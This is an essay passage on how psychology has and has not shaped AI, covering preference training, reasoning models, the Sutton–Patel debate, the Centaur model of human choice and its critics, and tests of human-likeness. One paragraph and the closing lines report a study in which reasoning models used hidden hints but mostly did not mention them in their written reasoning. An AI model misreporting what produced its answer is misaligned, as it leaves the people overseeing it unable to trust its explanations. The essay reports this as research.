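P(A preferred) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 per cent. If the person prefers B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The language model then learns to give answers that score well. This is close to operant conditioning, as when B. F. Skinner trained pigeons by giving them food.

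Training AI systems on human preferences drew on psychology, though only a little. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues credit the formula they use to two statisticians and note that it is a special case of a choice rule from the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. They also knew of earlier programs that learned from human rewards, including TAMER (2009), whose designers took the idea of shaping from animal training. Gerd Gigerenzer lists GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with human preference ratings, among the successes that made little use of psychology.

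### Practice on checkable problems

In mathematics and programming, a computer can replace the human judge. The Chinese company DeepSeek described how it did this in a January 2025 report on its model R1. The model tries each problem several times, and a program checks the final answers.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Leaving aside some rescaling, training makes every step of the right attempts more likely and every step of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight are right, the differences are 0 and the model learns nothing, as an animal learns nothing from food it fully expects.

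Rewarding a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct closely resembles the law of effect. It also has the weakness that hampered Marvin Minsky's maze machine, since a pointless detour in a successful solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Even so, DeepSeek used it to raise a model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6 per cent to more than 70. The model had previously learned only to predict text, and DeepSeek did not first train it on worked solutions.

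DeepSeek's engineers took the method from other computer scientists, not psychologists. But comparing each reward with an average goes back to Ronald Williams, one of the three researchers who popularised backpropagation. He developed it in the field that Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton had opened with their models of conditioning. Sutton told Crair that reinforcement learning is "basically instrumental learning". Psychology therefore influenced this method more than it influenced text prediction, though the engineers of 2025 inherited that influence and may not have thought about it.

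### System 1 and System 2

The people who build and sell language models more often compare them with human thought than with animal learning. Two-process theories in psychology divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, effortful kind. Most adults know at once that 2 + 2 is 4, for example, but have to work out 17 × 24. Keith Stanovich and Richard West labelled the two kinds System 1 and System 2 in 2000, and Daniel Kahneman made the labels famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

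A language model that answers immediately struggles with 17 × 24. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised a model's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. They called such problems "system-2 tasks", and "system 2" came to be used for the models that OpenAI, DeepSeek and others then trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering.

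Most of this work was given its psychological label after the method had been developed, so by Gigerenzer's test it borrowed nothing from psychology. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. It started from two-process theory and from Newell, Shaw and Simon's description of problem solving as a search through a tree of possibilities. The program has a language model propose several next steps, judge how promising each looks, and back up from dead ends. On a puzzle that involves making 24 from four numbers using arithmetic, GPT-4 solved 4 per cent of the games by writing out its reasoning and 74 per cent with the search.

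A reasoning model has no separate mechanism for hard problems, although the two-system description suggests that it does. The same weights calculate each word of a proof and each word of small talk, and the only difference is that the model has its own earlier steps to work from. A person with pencil and paper is a better comparison. In Kahneman's account, System 2 also monitors System 1 and can overrule it. A reasoning model may write that it has made a mistake and start again, but it uses the same network to produce its answers and to check them.

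The written reasoning may also leave out what produced the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. People misreport their reasons too, so this doesn't prove that the models think in an inhuman way, but it is a good reason not to read their written reasoning as a transcript of slow thought.

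Psychologists disagree about whether people have two systems of thinking. Kahneman himself called the systems fictitious characters, useful for telling a story. Gigerenzer and Arie Kruglanski argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements follow the same principles. Their theory suits language models better than the two-system theory that engineers chose.

Crair goes further and calls the word "reasoning" psychologically confused, because a program trained by reinforcement needs only search and memory. This doesn't follow, because search and memory describe how the program learned, and a simple way of learning can produce a complicated way of working. For example, natural selection needs only variation and inheritance, but it produced people who can do algebra.

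### Sutton's case against imitation

Sutton also dismisses talk of reasoning as "marketing", but his main objection is to text prediction as a starting point. He explained it in September 2025 in *Richard Sutton*, an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he argues that predicting the next word is not a goal because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, only what a person would probably have said, so the model has nothing to check its knowledge against. A reinforcement learner can check its knowledge against the results of its actions.

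He added that language models cannot be surprised. If a user replies in a way the model did not predict, its weights do not change, whereas an animal would adjust.

Patel objected that models trained on mathematics problems do have a goal and had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that these models had a goal but said that mathematics is "more like standard planning", because its consequences can be computed, whereas a learner has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves.

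Sutton had already described his alternative in *The Era of Experience* (2025), written with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from a long stream of their own experience, with rewards that come from actual consequences. If raters judge a cake recipe without tasting the cake, a model that learns from their ratings can't find a better recipe than they can recognise on paper. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. It generated a hundred million proofs by trial and error, but it began with about 100,000 by human mathematicians, which makes it an awkward example for an opponent of imitation.

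Sutton also said in the interview that animals have basic processes for prediction and for trial and error but none for imitation, and that nothing like supervised learning happens in nature. Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton agreed but called such copying a small thing on top of what people share with other animals.

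Songbirds suggest that Sutton separates imitation from trial-and-error learning too sharply. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises for weeks until his own song matches it. In 2016 Gadagkar and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in singing finches signal whether a note came out better or worse than expected. The adult's song supplies the target, but nobody shows the young bird which muscles to move, so he learns that by trial and error. This supports Sutton's point about actions but contradicts his claim that nature has no use for imitation.

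### Patel's reply

Patel's reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), mainly argues that imitation and reinforcement are complementary. He holds that a model trained on human text can reach gold-medal standard with further practice, but that an untrained network would not get there by practice alone.

Suppose a model that has learned from text solves a hard problem once in 20 attempts. In 16 attempts, it has a 56 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^16) of succeeding at least once, so it often has a success to learn from. A blank network that produces random symbols might succeed less than once in a trillion attempts, so it would get a reward of 0 every time and learn nothing.

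Patel also used the history of Go. AlphaGo learned from human games and was still superhuman, so in his view human data did no harm, even though AlphaZero did better without it. AlphaGo Zero's easy win over Master, a close relative that had started from human games, weakens his argument. However, Go is a poor guide to language. When two random players finish a game of Go, one of them wins, so an untrained network gets useful rewards from the start. A language model that began by typing at random would almost never prove a theorem, so it would get almost no reward to learn from.

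Patel's other argument is weaker. He called imitation "short horizon RL", in which each attempt is one word long and the reward depends on how well the model predicted the true word. But training gives a text predictor the correct word, not only a score for its guess, so it is correction rather than evaluation. Researchers had already lost sight of this difference around 1960.

Patel conceded to Sutton that models learn nothing from the enormous amount of computing they do after training, that they need far too much data, and that the supply of human text will run out. He expected that later systems would probably follow Sutton's vision, even if language models came first and helped to build them.

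### Ghosts, animals and alien intelligence

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded to the same interview in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He observes that researchers treat "The Bitter Lesson" almost as scripture and assume that language models obey it, while its author thinks they don't. Karpathy sides with neither. He argues that animals don't learn from nothing. A newborn zebra, for example, can run within minutes because most of its learning happened through evolution. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they use text prediction as a crude substitute and add reinforcement learning afterwards.

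In a conversation excerpted in Willison (2025), *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy told Patel that "we're not building animals" but "ghosts or spirits", digital entities that mimic people. He thought engineers could and should make language models more animal-like over time, and he named their inability to keep learning as one of their main defects.

Karpathy's view is the most useful of the three on whether machines should copy the mind. Sutton wants machines to copy how animals learn but not what people know, whereas text prediction copies what people have written, by a procedure that no animal uses in quite that form.

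The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that words such as "think" and "reason" fit AI. In the Quanta Magazine podcast interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and says that researchers lack good methods for measuring it. She recommends the methods of psychologists who study babies and animals, because these psychologists also have to infer what is going on inside subjects that can't reliably explain themselves.

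One of her warnings draws on Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out correct answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was responding to tiny movements that people made as he reached the right number. A correct answer does not show how a subject found it. A language model, for example, may answer a test question correctly because its training text included that question or one much like it.

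### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Clever Hans could not have answered a question that nobody knew the answer to. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes him saying he discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the community certified the proof as correct the next day, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

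This result supports Patel's position. A system first trained to predict human text contributed to a discovery that no human text contained, and no system without that initial training has done anything comparable in mathematics. The result also shows that learning by imitation does not limit a model to repetition.

Sutton describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, published earlier in 2026. The psychologist Donald Campbell had applied a similar formula to creative thought in 1960. Sutton argues that pure generative AI produces variations but can't evaluate them. He makes an exception for systems with a built-in test, and names AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code among those capable of true discovery. Lean is an unusually strict test of this kind. A human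 also guided the proof. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Few other kinds of work can be checked as strictly as proofs in Lean. Companies can give a model millions of mathematics problems with checkable answers, but nobody has an automatic test for a good research question. According to The Decoder, it is still unclear how far such systems can go beyond programming, games and other tasks with clear tests.

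The proof also cannot show that imitation was the best foundation. That would require a comparison with a system that learned from experience alone, and nobody has one that can attempt such problems.

### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left the company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans continuously on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* attributes the plan to what the founders call the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for any model to learn it all beforehand. A new employee, for instance, has to learn what particular clients like, which no amount of text about average clients can teach. Silver had left Google DeepMind in January to start his own company, Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn 2026, *Longtime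 Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*).

Oak Lab's first research post, summarised in The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI*, is about noise. Suppose a light always comes before food while ten lamps flicker at random. Ordinary training gives every weight the same learning rate, so on each trial the lamps that happen to be on get some of the credit for predicting the food. Oak Lab's method gives each weight its own learning rate. It raises the rate for the light, whose corrections keep going in the same direction, and lowers the rates for the lamps, whose corrections keep reversing.

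The method updates an algorithm that Sutton published in 1992. That year Sutton, the psychologist Mark Gluck and Paul Glauthier pointed out that the algorithm amounts to the Rescorla–Wagner rule with attention added, so that a learner comes to ignore irrelevant signals. The algorithm came from engineering and its psychological interpretation came afterwards, as with the delta rule and the theory of conditioning.

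Sutton now credits language models with a larger share of intelligence than his interview with Patel suggested. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his estimate of about a quarter. At a conference in Shanghai that July, he said that nobody can yet build his full design and that human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or 20 years, according to the Chinese journalist Hu (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*.

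## Language models as models of human thought, 2022–2026

Sutton and Patel were arguing about how to build a capable machine, but Marcel Binz, a cognitive scientist at the research centre Helmholtz Munich, wanted to use language models to study people. According to The New York Times (2025), ChatGPT and similar systems caught his attention because people could ask them about anything and get a sensible answer. Theories in psychology lack that breadth. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between risky options, but not how they learn or plan. Binz and his colleagues set out to train one language model to behave as people do in many different experiments, which is close to what Allen Newell had asked for in 1973.

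### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, describe the resulting program, Centaur. They first assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote the experiments by hand as plain text, with one document for each participant's session, containing the instructions and then every trial in order. In a gardening task, for instance, the text gives the number of leaves and branches on a tree, then records that the participant pressed J to reject it and that planting it would have earned 50 points.

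Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta lets anyone download. They froze those weights and added new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of the total. They trained only the new weights, adjusting them only to improve the model's predictions of participants' choices. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics chip.

Centaur is a borderline case of psychological AI by Gerd Gigerenzer's test. Its designers used a very large amount of raw data from psychology experiments, but no theory of how the participants thought.

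The score for each choice is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better. With two options, a model that gives each 50 per cent scores 0.69. A model that gives one option 80 per cent scores 0.22 if the person chooses that option and 1.61 if they choose the other.

For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with Llama and with 14 specialised models, including prospect theory and several kinds of reinforcement learning. They then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data.

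| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar game with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

With new participants, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Its average lead was clear, but people remain hard to predict. Centaur typically gave a probability of 64 per cent to the choice a person made (an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44), against 57 per cent for the specialised models.

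In the two-step task, which is the game with a new story, a participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then one of two aliens there, who may hand over treasure. In the new version, the participant travels by magic carpet. In the game with a third option, people choose repeatedly between sources of reward, and the training data contained only versions with two options or more than three. The specialised model scored 0.98, close to the 1.10 that comes from giving three options equal probabilities. It probably did so badly because Binz and colleagues had fitted it to a two-option game.

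The logic questions came from the American law school admission test, and the training data contained nothing like them. Such questions normally have five options, and giving each an equal probability would score 1.61. If the experiment kept that format, Centaur's 1.65 is better than Llama's score but slightly worse than the score from equal probabilities.

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like a participant from start to finish, because the model can see everything the person has done so far. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur play three games by itself. In one, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In another, it correctly predicted human players' moves 64 per cent of the time and artificial players' moves 35 per cent of the time. People had also found the artificial players harder to predict.

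### Using Centaur to improve a theory

Binz and colleagues gave an example of how Centaur, which they did not present as a theory, could help to find one. In an earlier experiment, participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts who differed in reliability. From the data, DeepSeek's R1 generated the rule that people choose the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but its error score was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

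The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule missed. In each, the participant had chosen a product with fewer good ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. The researchers replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the error score fell to 71.7. The new rule is as accurate as Centaur and simple enough for a person to understand.

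The example covers one small experiment, and psychologists already knew about both strategies, counting and following the best expert. Centaur's contribution was to show how much of people's behaviour the rule had left unexplained. Without Centaur, researchers would have needed a much larger experiment to find this out.

### Prediction without mechanism

Some of Centaur's sharpest critics work on cognitive architectures. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call it a model of behaviour without cognition. ACT-R, one such architecture, could not represent a person whose memories become easier to recall the longer they go unused. Given the data, Centaur could learn to predict such a person as readily as a real one. Its success therefore does little to explain why people behave as they do rather than in some other way. Orr and colleagues add that if Centaur had failed, nobody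 would have known which idea about the mind to give up.

Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur has 7,000 weights for every choice in its data, but Binz and colleagues trained only about 105 million of the weights, or ten per choice, and tested the model on people whose choices were not in its training data. The objection that Centaur was not compared with any model built with ACT-R or Soar is stronger. Orr and colleagues also note that Centaur and the participants did different tasks. In one experiment, people saw colours on a screen and had to press a key quickly for one colour and do nothing for the other, while Centaur read sentences reporting which colour had appeared. Nobody has tested whether people behave the same way when given the text version.

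Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human thought and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, their tests found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, accept that Centaur predicts well but report that the behaviour it generates by itself diverges from human data. This conflicts with the three simulations by Binz and colleagues and matters to anyone hoping to replace human participants with a program.

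When the psychologist Gary Lupyan told The New York Times that the goal of his field is understanding, not prediction, Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet offer a new theory, "at least not out of the box". He hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories, and he planned to make the database five times as large. The published article had already moderated its claims. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), the first version, presented the program as a unified model of cognition, while the published version calls such a theory the next step.

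### Tests with altered instructions

A model might also predict people's choices without using information about the task. In an early test of this, reported in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still did much better than the specialised models.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further by changing the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur had captured best. In one condition, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. In the third, they deleted everything except the letters that stood for the participant's choices.

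Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both without instructions and when told to output J. Given only the string of letters, it still beat them on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the task. For example, some people tend to repeat their last choice and others to alternate, and a model can use these habits to predict choices regardless of what the choices mean.

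The string of letters is the most damaging result, because the specialised models knew the rules and the rewards and still lost on two tasks. The other conditions are weaker evidence. Most of the rules can be inferred from the record of each trial, which shows what the participant chose and how many points that earned. The order to output J is an odd test for a program that predicts other people, because the record showed participants ignoring the order from the first trial, and a good predictor should have expected them to continue. However, a person who received the order would probably have obeyed, which supports the complaint that Centaur is not a good stand-in for a participant.

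Centaur also did best with the original text in every comparison, so it does use the instructions to some extent. Live Science asked Binz and his colleagues about the study but had received no answer when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks do not refute the whole programme but do "shift the burden of proof".

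### The Lapiths

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) described LAPITHS, a method for testing whether a program that matches human behaviour also works the way people do. They applied it to the two-step task.

Da Pelo and colleagues first tried to show that Centaur's accuracy is nothing special. They gave five general language models access to a file describing the game and scored them on 300 human decisions. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, where lower is better, against 0.51 for Centaur in the original study. But the file listed which aliens had treasure on each trial, which the participants could not know. When the researchers removed this information and retested two of the models, their scores rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing. They report this control themselves, but it undoes much of the comparison.

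Their second argument, which doesn't depend on those scores, compares Centaur with the usual theory of the two-step task. According to that theory, people learn a little from each prediction error, combine where each spaceship usually goes with how good each planet is, and hold only a few things in mind. Centaur's weights do not change during the game, it has no separate calculation of where a spaceship is likely to go, and it can consult the entire record of the session. Da Pelo and colleagues find that it meets one of four requirements drawn from the theory, which is to keep information available between the choice and the reward.

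This is good evidence that Centaur doesn't work as the theory says people do, but weaker evidence that it doesn't work as people actually do, because the theory might be wrong, and the specialised model built on it predicted people's choices less well than Centaur did. Da Pelo and colleagues also combine their judgements into a plausibility score of 0.42 out of 1, which ranges from 0.32 to 0.51 when they weight the judgements differently.

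Binz and colleagues found that activity inside Centaur predicted participants' brain activity better than activity inside Llama did. Da Pelo and colleagues showed general language models one example of activity in 14 brain regions and asked for predictions. Their predictions correlated with real scans at up to 0.93, though the models may have done little more than repeat the example. The two methods are too different to compare directly, but a high correlation with brain activity can evidently be easy to get.

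### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, told The New York Times that prediction was "a red herring" in Centaur's case. She had already helped make a more general argument in 2024, when Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues published a mathematical proof that learning from data cannot produce human-like AI in a practical amount of time.

A problem is tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. If the time grows with the square of the size, for example, doubling the size quadruples the time. If the time instead doubles with every added item, even moderately large problems take too long to solve.

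Van Rooij and colleagues call their problem AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw examples of situations paired with human behaviour, and must find a program, no longer than a given limit, that behaves in a human-like way. They made the task easy on purpose. The examples contain no errors, the engineer may use any learning method, and the program only has to do somewhat better than chance:

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

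A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If there are 100 possible replies to a remark and 5 of them are human-like, a random choice succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The program must beat that rate by the margin ε.

The proof compares this problem with another that computer scientists already knew to be hard. In that problem, given examples of questions with yes-or-no answers, the task is to tell whether a short program answers every question correctly or no program of any reasonable length does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

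Suppose an engineer had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. The engineer could apply it to the yes-or-no examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did better than guessing, the first case would be true. If it didn't, the second would be, because in the first case the method would have found a program that worked. The method would therefore solve the hard problem quickly. Every problem in NP, a huge class that includes many scheduling and routing puzzles, would then have a fast solution too, if the computer may use random numbers. Almost all computer scientists believe this is impossible, so they would conclude that no such method exists.

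Van Rooij and colleagues do not deny that thinking is computation, but they conclude that any system built in the near future is at best a "decoy", and that researchers who treat one as similar to the human mind will understand the mind less well as a result. They want researchers to use AI as Newell and Simon did, as a source of tools for stating and testing theories.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that no method can learn quickly from every possible collection of situations and behaviours, but the engineer needs to learn only from the kind that people produce. Similarly, finding the shortest route through many towns is hard in general but easy if all the towns lie along one road. The hard cases in the proof are artificial yes-or-no puzzles, and nobody has shown that human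 behaviour resembles them.

Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Its defenders would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that the hard cases can occur in human behaviour. They would also have to account for the fact that any real learning method is biased towards some patterns over others, and that this bias may happen to suit the patterns in human behaviour.

This objection is convincing. The theorem holds for arbitrary data, but it doesn't settle whether human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy has not shown that it is. Centaur beats chance in nearly all of its experiments, which suggests that at least some human behaviour is learnable, though tasks such as choosing between slot machines represent only a small part of what people do.

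### Measuring human-likeness

Psych-101 consists mainly of experiments on learning and decision making that researchers could put into words. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, built a broader test from 258 experiments in 100 published papers. Some of the experiments use images or video, and most concern everyday reasoning about objects and people. Many of the questions, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to an accident, have no correct answer.

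An AI program drafts a standard description of each experiment, and a researcher checks it against the original until the two match. The same description then produces both a web page for human participants and a prompt for a language model. People and models therefore receive closely matched materials, which partly answers Orr and colleagues' objection about Centaur.

Wu and colleagues ran 50 language models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, ten times on each trial. They measured fit by R², which is 1 if a model's average answers rise and fall exactly in step with people's and 0 if they are unrelated. To see how well any model could do, they also compared the answers of two halves of the human participants.

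| Type of experiment | Best model | Agreement between halves of the human group |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger and newer models came closer to people, but the improvement was much slower than on tests of mathematics, science and programming, which is evidence against the idea that models become more human-like simply by becoming more capable. Wu and colleagues tested ordinary language models without training them on the experiments, as Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur, so the results don't show how human-like models could become. Each model also gave nearly the same answer every time, whereas people's answers differ, so to compare the spread of answers the researchers had to ask each model to estimate how people's answers would be distributed.

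Google DeepMind's scheme, set out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is instead meant to measure how close a system is to artificial general intelligence, understood roughly as the ability to do everything the human mind can do. Matthew Botvinick and Shane Legg, who co-wrote the paper, had also helped to write DeepMind's 2017 reply to Lake and colleagues. Drawing on research in psychology and neuroscience, the paper identifies eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of these, make ten.

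Burnell and colleagues propose giving a system a wide range of unpublished tests for each of ten faculties, and giving the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's score on a faculty would be the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would probably cope with many real situations, while one with a serious weakness in any of them would probably fail at some things most people can do. The paper illustrates the method with three invented systems and does not score a real one. It says that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

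For the DeepMind scheme, Burnell and colleagues take the list of abilities from psychology but deliberately ignore how a system achieves them. DeepMind's scale and CogGym's can therefore rank the same program in opposite ways. If most people get a probability puzzle wrong in the same way, a program that always solves it gains on DeepMind's scale and loses on CogGym's.

### Whether machines should think like people

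A program used in place of people has to make the same mistakes they do. Binz and colleagues suggest testing an experiment on Centaur first, to find the design that will produce the clearest result with the fewest participants. Wu and colleagues mention testing products on simulated customers. Even Orr and colleagues would still use Centaur to predict behaviour where an error would do little harm.

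The case is less obvious for a program that works for people. A 2026 position paper argues for mirroring human reasoning on the grounds of delegation and mutual understanding. For example, a human assistant told to book the cheapest flight to Rome would not choose a 27-hour journey with three changes to save £5, although the instruction permits it. If a program weighs price against convenience as people do, its user can leave such preferences unsaid and predict what it will do. People can also follow and correct reasoning more easily if it resembles their own.

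Editors of a 2026 workshop on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, hold the opposite view, that machines need not copy human social cognition. This is plausible, because understanding someone is different from thinking like them. For example, people tend to forget that others don't know what they know, so a teacher may skip a step that seems obvious. A tutoring program should be able to predict that the pupil will be lost, and there is no reason to give it the teacher's blind spot.

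The argument from delegation also assumes more than the flight example requires. The program has to know that its user would hate the 27-hour journey, and it could learn this by any method that works, from people's writing or the user's past bookings. Reasoning like its user's would make its decisions easier to predict, but would also bring in human faults such as the framing effect. The case is stronger for making a program explain itself in terms people can follow, provided the explanation is true. The tests of Claude and R1 with hidden hints showed that this cannot be assumed.
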